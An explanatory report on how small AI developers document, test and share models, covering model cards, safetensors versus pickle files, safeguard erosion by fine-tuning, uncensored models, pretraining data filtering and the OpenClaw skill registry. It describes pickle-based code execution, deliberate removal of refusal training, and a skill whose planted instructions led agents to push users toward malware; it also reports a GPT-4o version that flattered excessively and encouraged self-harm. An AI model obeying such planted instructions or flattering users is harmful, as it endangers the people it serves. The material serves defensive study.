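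When a parent builds the system for a child, the child bears the risk, but the parent has about as strong a reason to be careful as a patient building their own would. The developer of a pharmacy chatbot has no such tie to the pharmacy's customers.

### Amateur biology: good advice and no measurements

Some hobbyists edit the genes of bacteria or yeast in community laboratories or at home. Nearly all of this work is harmless. But in the worst case, an organism that escapes could reproduce and spread, so a mistake could cause harm far beyond the person who made it.

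In 2011 amateur biologists met in Europe and North America and drafted two codes of ethics. Both commit people to openness, education, safety and peaceful purposes. The instruction to "adopt safe practices" is uncontroversial, but it is so vague that no one could say for certain when someone had broken it, whereas a diver can see on the gauge when they have passed the one-third mark.

Their practical advice is more useful. DIYbio.org, a network for amateurs, set up an online service in which biosafety professionals answered questions. In 2020, community laboratories and safety specialists published a free handbook covering topics such as risk assessment, waste and training. Many community laboratories also accept only low-risk organisms, and their managers, unlike people who write codes, can refuse a project. The managers have no such power over somebody working in a garage.

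Nobody appears to have measured how many amateurs follow the codes or the handbook. There is no full list of people to survey, no routine inspection of home laboratories in most places, and no common system for reporting accidents. Amateurs have been doing this for well over a decade without a known disaster, which is reassuring about the risk so far. But we can learn little about the codes from that record, because most amateurs work with organisms that would be unlikely to hurt anyone even if people ignored every rule.

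### How much does self-protection explain?

Self-protection explains less than the inequality suggests. The untrained divers had every reason to want to live, but 125 of the 208 died on dives without a continuous guideline. Many were students or young people who probably had no idea how quickly they could lose the way out. Their q was close to 1, but they badly underestimated L, the harm that the guideline would prevent. Exley used the deaths of divers to show people much like them how large L was.

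People who build their own aircraft have the same problem in a milder form. They bear most of the risk, yet their accident rate is well above that of pilots of factory-built aircraft. They seem to take good care of the structure, which they can see and worry about, but overlook faults in fuel systems and their own lack of practice in an unfamiliar aircraft. People protect themselves from dangers they know about, so a community has to keep finding the causes of accidents and telling newcomers. A small AI team might neglect even a risk to itself, such as an agent skill that steals the team's passwords, if nobody has explained it.

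When a project also endangers other people, the desire to protect oneself isn't enough to keep it safe, even among people who understand the danger. An openpilot driver may know why the camera is there and still find it annoying, so comma.ai also uses a ban. A similar ban would rarely work for language models, because their forks usually need nothing that the original developer could withhold.

Selection makes the safety rules in all of these communities look more effective than they are. Suppose careful divers have a 1% chance of a serious accident, careless ones have a 4% chance, and training has no effect. If 80% of the people who take the course are careful, compared with 30% of those who don't, the trained group will have an accident rate of 1.6% and the untrained group 3.1%, so the course will seem to roughly halve the risk. Of the studies here, only CREATE was designed to rule this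 out.

The same problem will affect most studies of AI developers. Developers who write long model cards and answer surveys would probably have tested their work anyway.

Selection is a nuisance for researchers, but it also improves safety. A locked cave and an app that users have to build themselves both turn some people away, which helps even if those people learn nothing. AI development has lost much of that protection, because downloading a model takes minutes. Hobbies may be losing it too, because a coding agent can now build an insulin-dosing app for someone who hasn't read any of the instructions.

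## What do small AI developers document and test?

Someone who downloads a model has to judge it mostly from its model card. Researchers can count thousands of these cards but can see much less of the testing behind them, so most figures on developers' safety practices actually measure what developers publish.

### What model cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

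| What they looked for | Models that had it |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 (99.6%) |
| An explicit licence | 425 (85.0%) |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 (75.2%) |
| An acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses | 106 (21.2%) |

The third row probably overstates how much the cards cover safety. Chae and colleagues don't define a safety-specific field, but they searched the cards for keywords based on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A card most likely counted if it contained at least one keyword. Some keywords, such as "malware" and "disinformation", are specific, but others, such as "capabilities", "availability" and "synthetic", appear in almost any technical document.

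The two most common categories were information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with 288 and 256 models. The keyword lists for both include "capabilities", so a model card that mentions "strong multilingual capabilities" could count under both without discussing safety. Chae and colleagues also found that safety sections often contained only a general warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no explanation of what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed.

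These 500 models are about one in 6,000 of those on Hugging Face. They matter because people use them so much, but many come from large companies, including 96 from the Qwen family. The figures therefore reflect the documentation small developers receive more than what they write.

Among the 500 models, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of the keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more of the keywords and Qwen fewer. Because all 500 models are very popular, this comparison can't show whether they have better cards than a model with 50 downloads.

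### Bills of materials

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is a much larger study that covers less popular models. The researchers started with 2.94 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organization, to generate AI bills of materials, which are structured, machine-readable lists of a model's components and properties. The tool builds each list from whatever the developer has published and scores its completeness out of 100.

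The average score was 54.3, and scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. Twenty of the points are for fields such as the list's format and serial number. Every list contained these, presumably because the generator fills them in automatically, so the average doesn't mean that developers had documented about half of what they should. On the part of the score that covers model-card information, the average was only 19.5%.

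| Field | Lists that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

The zeros are suspicious because intended use has been a standard part of model cards since researchers proposed them in 2019, and at least a few of nearly 98,000 developers must have filled it in. The generator probably failed to detect what they wrote, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The same problem could explain the 0.2%, since nearly every list had a description but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. The generator may have missed some safety assessments too, so 9.8% is a rough figure.

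Developers who documented one thing tended to document others. Among models with a licence, a named dataset and a research paper, 28.6% had a safety-risk assessment, compared with 1.3% of models with none of the three. Developers who have written a paper already have much of the text for a fuller model card, so writing one takes little extra work. They may also be more careful in general.

The 269 lists with the highest score included many for quantized copies of well-known models. The people who made these copies may have kept the original model's card. If so, the test results on the card are for the original model.

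### Why one study found 75% and the other 10%

The two studies differ in both their samples and their definitions. Both looked for much the same thing when they checked for licences, so the gap in licence rates roughly indicates the effect of the different samples alone. That gap was 12 points, with a rate of 85.0% among the top 500 and 73.1% in the larger sample. The gap for safety information was 65 points.

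This suggests that most of the safety gap comes from the definitions. Chae and colleagues apparently counted any card with a relevant word, whereas Erfan and colleagues counted only text that the generator recognized as a risk assessment. The comparison isn't conclusive, because assessing risks takes much longer than the few seconds needed to choose a licence, so less popular developers might be especially likely to skip the assessment. Still, these results don't show that popular models are nearly eight times as likely to have had a safety test.

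### What the pharmacy team could learn from a card

Suppose the quantized Qwen model that the pharmacy team downloaded has a short model card with five pieces of information. This card is invented, but it has the gaps that Chae and colleagues describe.

| On the card | What the programmer learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and file size | Where the copy came from, and that it fits on her graphics card | Whether the lab trained the original on other models' output |
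| Apache 2.0 licence | She may sell a product that uses the model | That Alibaba also has a usage policy |
| Test scores copied from the original card | How well the full model performed | Whether rounding the parameters changed its behaviour |
| "May produce inaccurate or dangerous content" | The publisher doesn't promise that it is safe | Which dangers anyone tested for, and what they found |
| The publisher's username | Where to leave a comment | Whether anyone would act on a report of bad medical advice |

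Qwen's usage policy restricts high-risk uses. Chae and colleagues found that Qwen's model cards and licences don't refer to the policy, so a programmer could read them without learning that it exists.

The word "dangerous" alone would count as a safety keyword in this card, but the card gives the programmer almost no help in deciding whether the model can answer questions about medicines. Chae and colleagues propose a template that would help much more. Developers would use it to report how often the model refuses harmful requests, including ones disguised as role-play, along with the number of test questions, who judged the answers and when. They would also state whether they tested for medical harms and whether they repeated the safety tests after changing the model. Anyone who modifies the model is supposed to update or replace the card, because the results apply only to the exact version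 the developer tested.

The template has eight main sections and dozens of boxes, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer who converts models. Three lines stating what the publisher tested, on which file, and what went wrong would give the programmer much of the benefit.

### What developers report at each stage

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software with existing models, surveyed another 86, and examined 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Only six of the 16 interviewees worked in small organizations or on open-source projects, so the study isn't specifically about small teams.

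Developers did the least safety work when choosing a model. Five of the 16 described studying information about a model's risks, and three described examining the data. Eight relied on companies to have taken precautions. An open-source developer who noted that many people choose Meta's models said, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." If the company has tested the model only for general use, a team that uses it for pharmacies may end up with no relevant testing.

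Testing was much more common during development. Fourteen of the 16 said they tested for failures, but their methods varied widely. One developer's team picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another used automated scoring and sent the lowest-scoring answers to people for review. One admitted that they handled the problems they could see but not the ones they hadn't expected, which is a serious limitation when developers don't know their users.

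In the survey, 16% of respondents gave low priority to testing for bad model behaviour, compared with 27% for misuse. The inequality predicts a difference in this direction, because misuse often harms people who aren't customers. But the gap is modest, and "bad model behaviour" included biased and offensive output, which can also harm non-customers. Most respondents reported testing for both, which suggests either that they care about more than their own costs or that they gave the answer they thought sounded responsible.

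Developers paid even less attention after release. Seven of the 16 monitored their models' inputs and outputs, and nine collected user feedback about failures. Collecting feedback was the least frequent practice in the survey, and 13% of respondents never did it. Several open-source developers released their software "as is" and rarely looked at feedback afterwards.

Some failures depend on how people use the product, so a developer who tests thoroughly before release but ignores users afterwards could easily miss them. About 31% of the incidents involved irresponsible or unintended use, or people relying too heavily on the software. Survey respondents rated this concern least important, although they still gave it 4.2 out of 5.

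Documentation shows the conflict between individual burdens and shared benefits most clearly. Respondents want information from the developers whose work they build on, but don't always document their own work for others. Other people's poor documentation tied with a shortage of staff as the challenge they felt most strongly, yet between 24% and 34% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, gave their own documentation low priority.

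Some small developers would document more if they knew what to include. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Madaio and Li (2025) interviewed 17 developers who document generative AI models on open platforms. The developers were unsure what to include, how to evaluate their models and report the results, and who in the development chain should do the work. A good template could fairly easily show them what to include, but evaluation takes skill, and a template can't make others accept responsibility for the work.

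The interviews and survey probably make developers' practices look better than they are. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and only 13 took part, so those who agreed to an hour's conversation about AI safety may well be more careful than the rest. The researchers also relied on what people said they did and didn't check their test files.

### What start-ups lack

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In more than 120 of them, safety and fairness work got less support than building and launching products. Large companies have improved, especially since 2023. Many now have specialist staff and regular procedures for testing and documentation, and some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

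Six of the studies report that start-ups find this harder. In one, people in small businesses knew they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive kept them from doing much of it. Awareness campaigns would probably not help such firms much, because the firms already agree that the tests matter.

Small developers most obviously lack money and time. An interviewee at a small company told Gao and colleagues that it didn't have a big budget, and 74% of survey respondents agreed that money and time were a challenge. Even in large companies, the people responsible for safety often have to work within a product team's schedule and do only superficial tests. But a large company can usually survive a delayed launch, whereas a start-up may run out of money.

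A free tool makes a test cheaper to run, but a small firm still needs someone who can choose the right test and understand the result. Some developers in the review ran every fairness measure in a free toolkit without understanding what each one meant. Others tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details.

Organizational support means someone has the authority to require a practice and give people time for it. In Gao and colleagues' interviews, one developer's company required staff to encrypt datasets before moving them. Another developer's small team had only a verbal agreement that devices with sensitive data would stay in the office. Gao and colleagues describe the first company as large and the second as small, but their participant list puts both developers in small organizations. If the list is right, the example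 suggests that a small firm can adopt a strict written rule without a large firm's resources.

Many safety teams at large companies are badly understaffed, and some employees fear that their reviews have become a box-ticking exercise, so large companies are not a reliable standard either. Most of the 161 studies looked at predictive or traditional machine learning, without a specific focus on generative AI, so they provide little evidence of how newer tools change the work. A small team can now ask an AI model to write test questions or draft a model card, which should save time and some money, but the team still has to judge whether the questions are relevant and the card is accurate.

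### The problems developers manage to fix

Developers' public discussions are a useful check on what they tell interviewers. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a classifier to find 312,868 discussions about security in AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub. They then read a sample of 753 and recorded the problems and solutions developers mentioned.

| Where it arose | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
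|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| Outside packages, tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| The model | 164 | 33 |
| The data | 77 | 6 |

A change in one part of a project can solve a problem in another, so these counts aren't repair rates. Still, solutions were much scarcer for data and models, which have no faulty line of code to correct. The main solutions for models were careful prompts and content filters, which work around the fault without changing the model.

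Ordinary software settings can create serious security risks. In one discussion, a developer warned that users of ComfyUI, a program for running image-generating models, had unknowingly exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet by starting it with a particular option. A stranger could have taken complete control of them. The setting takes seconds to change, so the problem was that users didn't know about the danger.

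The study defines security broadly. Its largest category includes crashes caused by incompatible files and software, which developers would want to fix even if they didn't care about safety. The sample also includes projects run by Microsoft and Google. The study is therefore good evidence about which problems AI developers find difficult, but weaker evidence about small teams' priorities.

### Tests that nobody ran and tests that nobody published

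An empty safety section in a model card doesn't show whether the developer ran no tests or ran them and kept the results private. If 10 out of 100 model cards report a safety test, 60 developers could have run one and 10 published it, or only 10 could have run one and all of them published it.

The right next step depends on whether developers have unpublished test results or haven't run the tests at all. If they have results, a registry could easily collect many of them by adding a box to its upload form. If they haven't run the tests, most would leave the box blank or fill it with vague assurances, and they would need time, expertise or a ready-made test instead. An unpublished test can still protect a product's customers, but it doesn't help the next developer who wants to use the model.

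Nobody appears to have counted how many small developers ran a safety evaluation in 2025 or 2026. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of AI agents in use, including some from start-ups. They found plenty of information about what the agents could do but much less about safety and risk management. They corresponded with developers as well as reading public documents, so developers could mention tests they hadn't published. The missing information is therefore slightly stronger evidence of missing tests than an empty model card would be, but a company can still decline to share its results.

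*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) has separate categories for evaluation and safety, but it covers only 30 agents, chosen to favour widely used products over smaller ones. That makes sense for studying the most influential agents, but it leaves out the many small agents like the pharmacy team's, which together may reach a lot of people.

Unpublished testing is probably common among small developers. The best clue is that 14 of 16 interviewees said they tested for failures, while only 9.8% of bills of materials included a safety-risk assessment. But these figures come from different groups, and some interviewees asked only a few random questions as tests, so we can't tell from the figures how much serious testing goes unpublished. A researcher could find out much more by picking a few hundred models with empty safety sections and asking each developer for the test questions, the results and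 the date.

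## Which safeguards last when AI models are shared and modified?

A developer who tests nothing still inherits some protection from the people who made the model. One protection is a file format that cannot carry hidden code, which has spread widely since 2022. Safeguard training also comes with the model, but some developers remove it on purpose and others damage it without noticing.

### Model files that run code

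To share a model, a developer has to save it as a file that other people's programs can turn back into a working model. Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in format for this called pickle, and for years it was the usual choice.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild whatever the developer saved. Most of them are harmless, such as creating a list and filling it with numbers. But some models need a function to rebuild their parts, so an instruction can also tell Python to find a function by name and run it. An attacker can use this to add an instruction that sends the user's passwords to another computer. Python runs it while loading the file, and the model may work normally afterwards. Security specialists have warned about this since 2011, and researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or let an outsider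 control the computer.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to remove the danger of a model file running harmful code when it is loaded. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header lists the name and type of each table of numbers in the model, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory and doesn't run any code from the file. But the file can't hold the model's structure or any custom code, so the program that loads it has to supply those.

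The safetensors format protects the computer that loads the model, but it doesn't protect the pharmacy's customers, because a safetensors file can still contain a model that gives dangerous advice about dosage.

### How safetensors spread

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were created before the safetensors format and updated in 2024. Owners added safetensors files 418 times, and 95.7% of those additions came from Hugging Face's automatic converter. The converter copies a model's weights into a safetensors file and opens a pull request, which the owner can accept with a click.

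Of the repositories that added the new format, 98.7% also kept the old file. Owners had a decent reason, since deleting it could break programs that still used it, but anyone who loads the old file faces the same risk as before.

The converter's record looks worse across a wider group of 35,094 repositories, where 83.5% of its proposals were still open. An open proposal doesn't necessarily mean the owner rejected the format, because anyone can ask the converter to make a proposal to any public repository, including one whose owner left years ago. When Hugging Face's own staff made the request, 93% of the proposals were accepted. The share of all proposals that owners accepted rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

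Some owners hesitated out of caution. In the few proposals with a real discussion, owners wanted to check that the new file gave the same results, and several reported files that crashed or performed worse. In February 2024, security researchers showed that an attacker could hijack the converter because it had to load pickle files to convert them. Ignoring a stranger's offer to replace a model was quite good security practice.

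Speed also helped safetensors gain users. When someone asked why they should bother with the format, one developer replied that the precaution mattered less than the fact that the files "are loaded much faster". Faster loading adds to a developer's private benefit in the adoption inequality, so someone who never thinks about attackers may still switch.

By March 2025 the new format was common, but many repositories still contained pickle files. *Pickleball* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, to focus on what people actually download. It found pickle files in 44.9% of them, and 21% had only pickle. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, though the count doesn't show which file people used.

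PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, has a loader for pickle files that can refuse every function not on a short list of safe ones. Version 2.6 made this the default. But the list excludes functions that some harmless models need. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had a model the safe loader would reject. The maintainers of at least one library responded to such rejections by turning the protection off for all their users. Kellas and colleagues' own tool instead works out which functions each library's models need. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only about 80% of the harmless ones.

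Safetensors therefore supports the prediction that defaults outlast practices people have to choose. The converter and the safe loader changed how models were loaded on thousands of computers whose owners had given pickle little thought. But when the default stopped a model from loading, someone upstream removed the default, and downstream users probably never knew.

### How flagged models reach applications

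Registries scan the models they host and post warnings about suspicious ones. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched outside Hugging Face for 16,977 of its models that a security company's database had flagged by January 2026.

| Where they looked | Flagged models they found | How far the models had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
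| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications running on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

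The totals overstate the danger somewhat. The model with the most references is a tiny test file that programmers use to check software. A flag also doesn't prove that there was an attack. Kellas and colleagues inspected one popular model with a warning on its page, read the library's source code, and concluded that the model was harmless. The database had flagged only 43 of the 419 derived models, although many of the others may not have been scanned.

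The way developers load these models is more worrying. Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring step in the code for checking where a model came from or whether anyone had altered it. They also found 533 places where a program loaded a model with a pickle-type flaw in a way that could trigger the flaw. In about half of them, the developer used a function with no protection. In the rest, the developer had left out a protective setting or turned it off. Leaving it out may be safe with recent versions of PyTorch, which protect by default, so some of these programs are probably less exposed than they look.

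Many of these developers may also miss the warnings. Hugging Face shows them on the model's page, but a programmer who copies three lines of code from a tutorial may never open that page, and the program downloads the model without interruption. If the pharmacy team's agent came with a flagged model built in, the programmer would see the warning only if she looked up the model's page.

### Losing safeguard training by accident and on purpose

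Safeguard training makes a model refuse some requests by changing its weights, the same billions of numbers that store its grammar and its knowledge of medicines. The file has no separate mechanism that enforces refusals, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further and change whether it refuses.

This can happen without any bad intent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, compared with the pharmacy programmer's four thousand, severely weakened a model's safeguards. A filter for toxic text would not have caught those 100 examples.

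Her model may still be safe, because the damage varies a lot with the data. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from under 10% to as much as 87%, but the researchers had chosen the recordings most likely to weaken the safeguards. A typical set of customer messages should do less damage. The programmer could check by giving the model the same hundred harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, which would take an hour or two. If it declined 95 before and 60 after, she would know that its safeguards had weakened.

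Many developers could not run a before-and-after test because they started with a model that someone else had already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organizations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training. It proposes a patch that a developer could apply without retraining the model. The patch could help the pharmacy team, but only if the team knew that its model needed one.

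Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to build safeguards that resist it. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked these safeguards, the best lasted several hundred training steps, which takes little work for someone who already has the equipment. The review concludes that people can undo the safeguards in any model with enough data and training, so a lab can only hope to make removal tedious.

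10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) estimates how often people remove the safeguards from open-weight models. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026 and counted 3,471 original models with intentionally removed safeguards, plus 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 per original. The count is approximate because one AI model sorted all the search results and no person checked its accuracy. Some models may also be counted more than once, because 10a Labs counted repositories and two repositories can hold the same model.

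These models make up well under 1% of the more than three million on Hugging Face. Their share of use could be higher, since models of this kind appeared on the registry's trending list in October 2026. Not every user wants to do harm. A novelist may want a model that will write a murder scene, and a security tester may need one that will discuss attacks. But people who do want to cause harm can use the same file, and whoever uploads it has no way to tell these users apart.

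These models remain available because they have been copied. After the study finished collecting data, an account that had published hundreds of them disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies still circulate. They are in other accounts, file formats and registries, so removing the original removes only one of several sources.

### Do licences, model cards and moderation follow the copies?

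Some labs try to keep control of their models through the licence. An ordinary open-source licence lets people do nearly anything with the code if they credit its author. Several AI licences forbid some uses, such as military applications or disinformation, and usually require anyone who shares the model to apply the same restrictions to the recipients.

Licence restrictions on AI models are mostly dropped when developers build applications with those models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, matched nearly 7,000 popular models with about 136,000 GitHub repositories whose code used them. By their criteria, the application broke the terms of the model's licence in 35.5% of model-application pairs. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, only 0.4% of the applications kept a licence of that kind.

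The 35.5% depends heavily on those rules. The rate fell to 3.2% when the researchers applied a European Commission compatibility table that doesn't cover AI-specific restrictions. The legal position is also arguable, because many of these applications contain only a line of code that downloads the model, and a court might not treat that as passing the model on. The 0.4% is harder to dismiss because, whatever the law requires, a person who reads only the application's licence will almost never learn that some uses of its model are forbidden.

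Carelessness probably explains more of these licence conflicts than defiance does. Jewitt and colleagues calculate that developers could fix 86.4% of them just by choosing a different licence for their application. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same drift between models on Hugging Face, where licences tend to become more permissive as developers build one model on another. The paper suggests that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action. That seems right for small developers, who have little reason to expect a lawsuit from a lab that doesn't know about them.

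Model cards are more often kept than licences when a model is shared and modified, but a copied card may still describe the original model. This is more misleading when a developer has damaged the safeguards by accident, because that developer does not know the card is wrong. Developers who remove safeguards deliberately tend to say so in the model's name to attract users.

As a last safeguard, a registry can take down a model that breaks its policy, but it first has to find the model among thousands of new uploads. Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to do this reliably. Labs can hide a watermark in a model to identify models derived from it, but ordinary changes such as quantizing or fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' parameters to see whether they are related. This takes little compute for one pair, but checking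 across Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

Taking a model down helps somewhat, because casual users who can't find it in the usual place may give up, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A lab also lacks the control over those copies that comma.ai has over openpilot's forks.

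### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A lab that can't stop a model from answering dangerous questions can try to prevent it from learning the answers. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses an enormous collection of text. If the lab removes the documents on a dangerous subject beforehand, the model has no hidden knowledge of that subject for a later user to uncover.

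O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents using a list of technical terms, and in one version a second program read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The stricter filter, which lacked this second step, removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters, and gave them multiple-choice questions on the subject.

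The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on those questions and about as well on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about the filtered-out subject, over ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also damage safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguards added after pretraining soon stopped working, but the filtered models did no better on the questions than before.

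This is a strong result for a loose network, because one lab adds the protection and every copy inherits it. The pharmacy team would have the protection without knowing about it and would be unlikely to remove it by accident.

Later experiments suggest that filtering can be more precise, but that its measured strength depends on how researchers test it. The following two studies used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

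*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to related subjects such as biology. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this reduced performance on medical text about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing whole documents. Both methods worked better in larger models.

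*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It measures how much fine-tuning on medical papers a filtered model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion parameters, 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, were enough. Also training the model to do badly on medical text at intervals during pretraining raised the figure about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of its pretraining text.

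The figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens are hard to compare because the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, and Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict the next word of a medical paper. A model can probably pick up the style of medical writing well before it learns much medicine. The models and filters differed too, so neither figure shows how long a filter's effect would last in a large modern model. Casper and colleagues mention one discouraging case, gpt-oss, in which researchers found the filter ineffective.

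Even a good filter has limits:

- It doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage with the answer in it, the models answered well. Adding a second safeguard prevented this, but nothing they tried survived both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.
- It suits facts better than behaviour. A model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory method, but it needs hardly any to be abusive, and filters for toxic text have not made models reliably harder to misuse.
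- It takes useful knowledge away from honest users. Software security is a difficult case, because a defender has to know much of what an attacker knows.
- It can't be added later. A small developer has no way to filter a model that a lab has already trained.

The last point matters most here because it leaves the decision to the labs. Casper and colleagues report that six of the ten most downloaded model families of 2025 came with at least a sentence about choosing training data for safety, though some of those sentences were about later stages of training. Only one developer, OpenAI, reported testing what happens when people tamper with the model. The others may have done more than they published. Anyone who wants the dangerous knowledge can choose the least filtered model available, so one lab's filtering achieves little if another lab releases an equally capable model without it.

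O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that their filter would stop a determined expert. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run 10,000 for little more money. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get, since the harmless research collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet measured how much this would slow a real attacker.

### Cost, benefit and reversibility

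| | Safetensors | Safeguard training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a small developer | One click to accept a converted file, and perhaps a test that it works | Nothing at first, then a new test after every round of fine-tuning |
| Benefit to the developer | Faster loading and a safer computer | Fewer embarrassing answers, but also refusals that some users dislike |
| Who suffers without it | Mainly the person who loads the file | Often someone who never chose the model |
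| What a person gains by undoing it | Very little | A model that does what they ask |
| Whether others can restore it | Yes, by converting the file again | Only in their own copy |

The fourth row probably explains most of the difference. Anyone can turn a safetensors file back into a pickle file in a minute, but people don't because the result would be a slower file. Safeguard training takes more skill to remove, yet thousands of repositories offer models without it because some users want the responses it prevents. Once one person removes it and shares the model, others can use that model without doing the work themselves, whereas a developer who keeps using pickle endangers only the people who load that file.

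Accidental loss of refusals is closer to the safetensors case than to deliberate removal. The pharmacy programmer gains nothing from a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and she would want to know if hers had stopped. If her fine-tuning software tested the model on a hundred such requests before and after each run and showed her both scores, she would see any drop without having to think of testing for it. Someone who wanted the refusals gone would use the same scores to check that the removal had worked.

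## What did the OpenClaw boom do to review?

The pharmacy team relies on an agent as well as a model, and installed a stranger's ordering skill from a registry. In early 2026 many people took the same risk with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and ClawHub, the registry where its users share skills. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as an experiment on his own Mac and published it under another name in November 2025. By mid-February it had 200,000 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub and 3,400 open pull requests, according to Aisle, the security company that also examined curl. Steinberger joined OpenAI that month and announced a foundation to look after the project.

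### What the agent can reach

People send OpenClaw requests through messaging apps such as Telegram. The program passes each request to a language model, then carries out the model's chosen action on the user's computer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that such an agent can use the shell (where a computer accepts typed commands), files, the web browser, stored passwords and messaging accounts. The agent has all the rights of the person who started it and no internal barrier to contain a fault in one of its parts.

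When a session starts, OpenClaw reads the skill's main file, SKILL.md, and gives the model the instructions in it along with the user's. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) explain in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that the model then can't tell which instructions came from the user and which from a stranger. If the stranger included an instruction to upload a folder, the model may request the upload, and the program has no basis for treating that request differently from any other.

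The attacker behind a skill called yahoofinance needed almost no code. In the skill's file, the attacker claimed that the skill required a helper program and explained where to get it. The helper was malware, and the skill had no other function. An agent that loaded the skill would pass these instructions on to its user, who might trust the agent and run the program. The attacker didn't have to get past OpenClaw's rules about which commands the agent may run, and the skill's own files contained no malicious program for a scanner to find.

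### Twice as many skills in 91 days

Xiong and Zhang (2026) measured the boom in *After the Party*, using copies of the ClawHub registry and OpenClaw's public history. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings on 23 March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June. Work on OpenClaw itself grew even faster. Developers made 2,151 commits (saved changes to the code) in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026, then 7,124 in June. New pull requests peaked in March at 16,859, or about 540 a day.

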